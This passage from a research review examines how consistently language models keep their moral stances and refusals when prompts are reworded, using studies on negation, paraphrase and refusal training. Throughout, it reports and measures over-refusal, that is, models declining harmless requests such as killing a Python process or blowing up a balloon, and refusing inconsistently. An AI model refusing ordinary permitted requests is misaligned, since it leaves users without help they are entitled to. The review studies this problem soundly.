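Negation is a stricter test, because a person who agrees that someone should do something must disagree that they should not. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and has just worked in a shop that would be easy to rob. The model reads either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store", then answers "agree" or "disagree" and gives its reasons. The researchers sampled 30 answers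 to each version at a temperature of 0.7.

They counted disagreement with the "should not" version as support for the action. On that measure, support among four small open models rose from 24% to 77% when "not" appeared. The underlying answers suggest a simpler explanation:

| Models | Agree that someone should act | Agree that they should not |
|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 23% |
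| Eight models from US companies | 25% | 66% |
| Four models from Chinese companies | 37% | 79% |

If a model always gave coherent answers and never considered an action optional, the two percentages in its row would add up to 100. For the small models they add up to 47, because those models disagreed with about three quarters of the proposals, with or without the word "not". This looks more like a habit of answering "disagree" than actual support for actions such as robbery. The US and Chinese groups come much closer to 100, at 91 and 116, though opposite errors by individual models can cancel out in these averages.

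The answer format caused further problems. No question followed the proposal, and the models had to choose "agree" or "disagree" before giving reasons. Human coders read 198 of the responses and found that 13% gave reasons that contradicted the stated decision. Of 102 responses counted as support for the action, 39 did not support it. After correcting for this, Elkins and Chun estimate that 34% of responses to the "should" version and 26% of responses to the "should not" version supported the action. This eight-point difference is still undesirable but far smaller than the headline figures. Some individual models may well have shifted by more than that, in opposite directions.

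The paper reports only uncorrected scores for individual models. The Negation Sensitivity Index is the difference between a model's highest and lowest rates of apparent support across four framings. Two of these framings add a goal, such as saving the daughter "even if it means he must rob the store", so the index measures more than sensitivity to negation. The index ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to 0.86 for two of the small models.

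Sampling noise does not explain these differences, since the index rose at temperature zero. Reasoning before answering seemed to help Grok 4.1, which scored 0.20 with reasoning and 0.47 without it. Reasoning helped less with the Reddit stories. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied the instructions, four reasoning models changed 19.4% of their verdicts, only slightly less than the models without extended reasoning.

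### What differences between companies say about training

Users of recent leading models can expect most decisions to stay the same when a prompt is lightly reworded. In the medical test, fewer than one answer in ten differed from the usual decision, and some of those would have differed even without the rewording. Stability is much less certain when a rewording changes who tells the story, adds "not" or alters the form of the answer. There is least evidence on complete paraphrases of everyday requests for advice. Newer models have also replaced the three in the medical test, which were current in early 2026.

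It is tempting to read the results for Claude as a verdict on self-critique training, because Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI. But Claude's position depends on the test:

| Test | Model | Result | Place, with 1st the steadiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion questions, kappa | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.665 | 1st of 5 |
| Opinion questions, raw consistency | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 90% | 3rd of 5 |
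| Moral stories, new point of view | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.8% flips | 2nd of 4 |
| Moral stories, instructions moved | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11% flips | 1st of 4 |
| Moral proposals in four framings | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Index of 0.42 | 10th of 16 |
| Moral proposals in four framings | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Index of 0.71 | 13th of 16 |

The differences found in these two tests could have come from something other than self-critique. Taken alone, the test with moved instructions might suggest that the constitution made Claude steady, while the test with moral proposals would suggest the opposite.

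Models from the same company can also differ as much as models from different companies. In the study by Elkins and Chun, the two Claude models were 0.29 apart on the index, while the average for Claude was 0.27 higher than the average for OpenAI's three models. Both Claude models scored higher than all three OpenAI models, but this would happen one time in ten if company made no difference. The confidence intervals are also wide, running from 0.20 to 0.67 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.16 to 0.62 for GPT-5.2.

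Elkins and Chun say their results don't show that models from Chinese companies are more robust, because a model's origin is confounded with its size and how the researchers accessed it. They also say their findings about four small open models don't extend to open models in general. The same caution applies to conclusions about training methods, which companies describe in much less detail than size or origin.

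Testing more Claude models would give a better estimate of how stable Claude models are, but it wouldn't separate the effect of self-critique from everything else Anthropic does. Separating them would require testing models from other companies that use the method, or Claude models trained without it.

Comparisons between closely related models are more informative. The two versions of Grok 4.1 differ mainly in whether they reason before answering, and the medical models that Alkaeed and colleagues tested can be compared with related general-purpose models of similar size. But the effect of medical training varied between model families, so a single matched pair trained with and without self-critique might not show whether self-critique makes answers more stable.

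Comparisons between companies can still help someone choose a product for a task, if the test resembles that task and uses the current version. They also provide weak evidence against the claim that self-critique training makes answers much steadier in general. If it did, Claude models should be near the top in most tests, unless something else about them cancelled the benefit, but their results are mixed. A moderate advantage or a disadvantage could easily be hidden by other differences between the models.

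## Tests of refusals under rewording

Anthropic first developed Constitutional AI to make a model harmless, so if self-critique training makes any answers more stable, refusals are likely to be among them. Rewording can also change refusals more abruptly than advice. A new wording might make advice about ibuprofen slightly more cautious, but a model usually either helps with a request or declines it, so a small change in the wording of a borderline request can switch the model from one to the other.

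The question "How do I kill a Python process?" is harmless because it is about stopping a computer program. Suppose a model's log-odds of refusing are 0.2 with this wording and −0.2 with "stop" in place of "kill". At a temperature of 1, the model refuses the first wording 55% of the time and the second 45% of the time. At temperature zero, it always refuses the first and always answers the second. In the earlier model of flips, this request has a margin near zero.

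Developers can make the threshold between answering and refusing less abrupt. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI moved away from "brittle, binary refusal boundaries" by rewarding safe and helpful answers instead of training the model to classify requests. A model trained this way can give partial help, so a test that sorts answers into refusals and non-refusals misses some of the variation between them.

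Tests of refusals need harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because a model that refuses everything is perfectly consistent. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026), a model trained only on harmful prompts refused 46.5% of ordinary instructions and 61.4% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, which are written to resemble unsafe ones. Harmless requests are also useful because any refusal of them is a mistake.

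### Contradictory refusals in ParaGuard

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built ParaGuard, a collection of about 10,000 harmless prompts. They took 2,000 prompts from three existing test sets and generated five paraphrases of each, for example by changing the formality or softening a keyword. Automatic filters removed paraphrases that strayed too far in meaning, barely changed the text or looked too risky. Each model answered every prompt once at temperature zero, and a program identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "sorry" or "can't".

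For each refused prompt, the researchers found the five most similar prompts that the same model had accepted. They scored how much the refused prompt differed from these five in its token embeddings, the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, and how predictable the whole text was to the model. The *Confusion Index* is the average score over all refused prompts. The *Confusion Rate* is the share of refused prompts that score at least 0.75, and the *Confusion Depth* is the standard deviation of the scores.

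| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Confusion Rate | Refused prompts scoring at least 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.1% | About 3,340 |
| o3 | 8.2% | 29.7% | About 260 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 41.3% | About 280 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.4% | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 40.9% | 204 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.9% | 2.5% | 5 |

Anonto and colleagues conclude that a stricter model is not necessarily more contradictory. Qwen 3 refused more than twice as many prompts as Qwen 2.5 but had a lower Confusion Rate, though that difference rests on only two prompts against five. The contrast between Qwen 3 and Mistral, which refused equally often, looks much more solid, but the 0.75 cut-off exaggerates it, since their average scores were 0.670 and 0.737.

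A larger problem is that the score rises as two texts become less alike. Suppose a model answers "How do I stop a Python process?" but refuses "How can I stop a Python process?" This is a clear contradiction, but the score would be low because the texts are nearly identical. The five accepted prompts can also come from anywhere in the collection, so they may not be paraphrases of the refused one. A model that consistently refused all six versions of a request could therefore still get a high score.

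The conclusion still holds arithmetically, because a model that refuses every prompt or none cannot contradict itself. Qwen 2.5 refused 204 prompts, so at most 204 of the roughly 2,000 groups can contain a refusal, and the model must have accepted every version in at least about 90% of the groups. Llama 2 13B's refusal count is compatible with almost any level of contradiction. The share of groups with both a refusal and an acceptance would show how often each model contradicted itself, but Anonto and colleagues report only their three scores and the overall refusal rates.

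They also say that refusals of low-risk paraphrases are the most contradictory, using Mistral 7B as their example. Among prompts that kept the original's meaning but shared few of its letters, the Confusion Rate was 27.3% for low-risk prompts and 27.8% for high-risk ones. It reached 59.4% only for low-risk prompts that shared more of the original's letters, so the difference may depend more on spelling than on risk.

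### Which words change

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured the effect of wording on refusals more directly. They took harmless prompts that a model refused and replaced one word with a synonym that had no association with harm, much like writing "stop" for "kill" in the question about Python. Each of eight open models answered every version ten times. The replacement lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. As a control, they replaced a word that had little connection to refusal, and the rate changed by at most 2 points.

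The control is important because the researchers had selected prompts that models refused. Some of those refusals would have happened by chance, so the rate might have fallen on a second attempt without any rewording. The small change in the control suggests that this effect was minor. However, the researchers used an analysis of the network to find and replace the word that pushed it most towards refusal, so an ordinary paraphrase would usually have a smaller effect. Two language models checked that the meaning stayed the same, but no people did.

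In a second test on harmless prompts, the refusal rate fell most in the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters, dropping 29 percentage points. The Llama model's rate fell by only 5 points, but it had originally refused just 13% of the prompts, so the new word removed more than a third of its refusals.

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found that wording mattered less. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, they asked 16 open models to classify texts, for example by how offensive they were, while adopting a persona such as "a Muslim person". The choice of model had the largest effect on false refusals, followed by the task and the persona, and the wording of the prompt had the smallest. Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the offensiveness prompts, while the later Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%.

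These results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues changed the instruction, from "Label this text as..." to "Classify the following text as...", but kept the sensitive material the same. Their nine prompt versions combined three such phrasings with three answer formats, and models refused more when they could answer freely, so part of the small effect they attribute to the prompt comes from the answer format.

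The same kind of rewording can also affect one model and not another. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested requests that began by saying they came from a lawyer. When the researchers paraphrased that opening, the number of refusals hardly changed for Llama (11 against 12 out of 200) but rose from 34 to 57 for Apertus. Llama's responses to individual requests may still have changed, with the changes cancelling out in the total.

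### Refusals that change without any rewording

Tests of refusals need a retest baseline too. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful prompts to Llama 3.1 8B 20 times each, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A larger Llama model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. For 32% of the prompts, the 20 labels were not all the same.

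Part of that 32% came from the judge. When Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the same answers, the figure fell to 27.3%. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of the answers from the two models they both labelled, with a kappa of 0.62. Claude also sometimes labelled identical answers differently. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers to each of 154 prompts, and Claude's labels differed for nine of those prompts.

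The middle category, partial help, also added label changes. Across the four models Larsen tested, an average of 24.9% of prompts had at least one changed label. Counting partial help as compliance reduced this to 17.8%, and counting it as refusal reduced it to 11.4%.

Rewording a judge model's instructions can change the measured rate of harmful answers more than replacing the judge does. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that this rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for answers from DeepSeek V3 across 12 versions of the judging prompt.

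In Larsen's study, with Claude as the judge, the share of prompts for which the label on Llama's answers changed between seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature zero to 23.6% at temperature 1. Changes were concentrated in requests where it is unclear whether helping would do harm. For 89% of the 112 requests involving copyright, the most common label covered fewer than 16 of the 20 answers, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm was that unstable.

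This uneven distribution makes it hard to guess a retest baseline from an average. Imagine two models that give their usual decision 90% of the time, on average, and whose answers don't depend on wording at all. Model A does so at the same 90% rate on every request. Model B always gives the same decision on 80% of requests and decides the rest by a coin toss. A researcher then sends each model six paraphrases of every request, once each:

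| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers to one request differ | 18% | 10% |
| Six answers to one request are not unanimous | 47% | 19% |

Model A would appear to give inconsistent answers to nearly half of all requests, even though wording had no effect on it. Subtracting a matching retest baseline, measured from six answers to the original wording, would correct this. Other studies can't use Larsen's 32% as their baseline because it comes from 20 answers spread over four temperatures. A single answer from Llama matched the prompt's most common label 92.5% of the time.

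### Training on reasons, with and without stock phrases

A refusal often begins with a stock phrase, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and then gives a reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated these two parts to see which one causes false refusals. They fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, keeping the requests the same and changing only the form of the refusals. They then counted how often each model answered harmless requests that resemble harmful ones (from XSTest and a similar set called OKTest) and how often it complied with harmful ones (from two further tests). These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

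| Refusals used in training | XSTest answered | OKTest answered | Compliance on the two harmful tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase only | 48% | 44% | 3% and 2% |
| Stock phrase, then reasons | 39% | 41% | 2% and 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% | 46% | 2% and 4% |
| One of 15 refusal phrases, then reasons | 55% | 55% | 2% and 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 60% | 2% and 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 80% | 72% | 4% and 5% |

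The model trained on stock phrases and reasons apologised and declined when asked "How do I blow up a balloon?", while the model trained on reasons alone gave instructions. The reasons-only model complied slightly more often with harmful requests on one of the tests, but its compliance with harmless requests rose far more, so it must have become better at telling the two apart.

The thank-you phrase did almost as much damage as the refusal phrase, although it has nothing to do with refusing. This suggests that the problem comes from starting every answer to a harmful request with the same words. A model can then learn to produce those words whenever a prompt contains a word like "shoot", regardless of what the user wants. Moving the refusal phrase to the end of the answer raised the share of XSTest prompts answered from 39% to 60%.

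Kim and Kim tested this explanation with five keywords. They chose one word at a time, added the stock phrase only to training answers for requests containing it, and then asked the model 50 harmless questions about each of the five. When "shoot" was the chosen word, the model answered 72% of the harmless questions about shooting, down from 88%. When another word was chosen, it still answered at least 88% of them. The result for "money" is less clear. The model answered 60% of those questions after training on reasons alone and 36% when "money" was the chosen word. But it answered only 42% when any of the other four words was chosen, so most of the drop was not specific to the keyword.

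A model that reacts to the word "shoot" will probably also change its decision when a synonym replaces it, as in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Kim and Kim's results therefore give some support to the argument that a model that learns reasons will be steadier across wordings. But adding reasons after a stock phrase did not help Llama, and it answered fewer harmless requests than with the stock phrase alone. The reasons helped only when the model no longer had to state its decision first.

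This may be relevant to the 2022 constitutional model, which usually explained its objections where the RLHF model gave canned replies. However, the study did not test self-critique. A larger Llama model edited refusals from an existing data set without using a constitution, and none of the trained models criticised or revised an answer. People could write refusals without stock phrases just as well. All the versions used supervised fine-tuning, so there was no preference-trained model to compare them with. The researchers also did not paraphrase the test requests, so the link to consistency remains a plausible prediction.

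### Refusals after known kinds of training

Larsen leaves the comparison of DPO with Constitutional AI to future work, and no published study appears to have compared the two by testing refusals on paraphrased prompts. The closest experiments compare how often models refuse after different kinds of training.

In the most relevant study, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained one model with human judgments about safety and another with a language model that checked answers against detailed written rules. Both used reinforcement learning and the same safety prompts. In a human evaluation, the model trained with rules answered 97.0% of harmless requests, compared with 84.7% for the model trained with human judgments. However, 97.3% of the rule-trained model's answers were free of disallowed content, compared with 100% for the other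 model.

The variance limit given earlier caps between-paraphrase variance at 0.03 for a model that answers 97.0% of harmless requests and at 0.13 for one that answers 84.7%. The rules therefore lowered the limit on how much refusals could vary across paraphrases of harmless requests, but slightly raised it for harmful ones.

This comparison is hard to interpret because the human data had a known fault. After the first training run, the model refused every harmless request in the test set because labellers had supplied too few examples of bad refusals. Mu and colleagues added data to fix this, but some of the imbalance may have remained. Their rules also required a short apology in many refusals, yet the model still answered nearly all harmless requests. Stock phrases may do little damage when training also includes many harmless requests that look risky, as it did here.

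Preference training can move a model's threshold for refusing even when the comparisons are not mainly about safety. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that DPO on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers, lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts by 9.1 percentage points in one model and 6.8 in another. The drop was less than 2 points on one set of harmful prompts and 12 to 16 points on XSTest's unsafe prompts, which may lie closer to the threshold. A change in the average refusal rate does not show whether a model has become more consistent across paraphrases.

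Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, came closer to testing self-critique. They trained five models to draft an answer, criticise it against principles supplied in the prompt, and revise it before replying. The trained models refused almost as often as the original models given the same principles (3,179 times compared with 3,224), but the share of refusals that offered neither an explanation nor an alternative fell from 18.1% to 7.5%.

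Changed decisions could again cancel out in these totals. The critique also happens while the model answers, whereas the 2022 method used it only to prepare training data. Bell and colleagues trained one baseline model with the 2022 method, but they compared how well its answers followed the principles, not its refusals.
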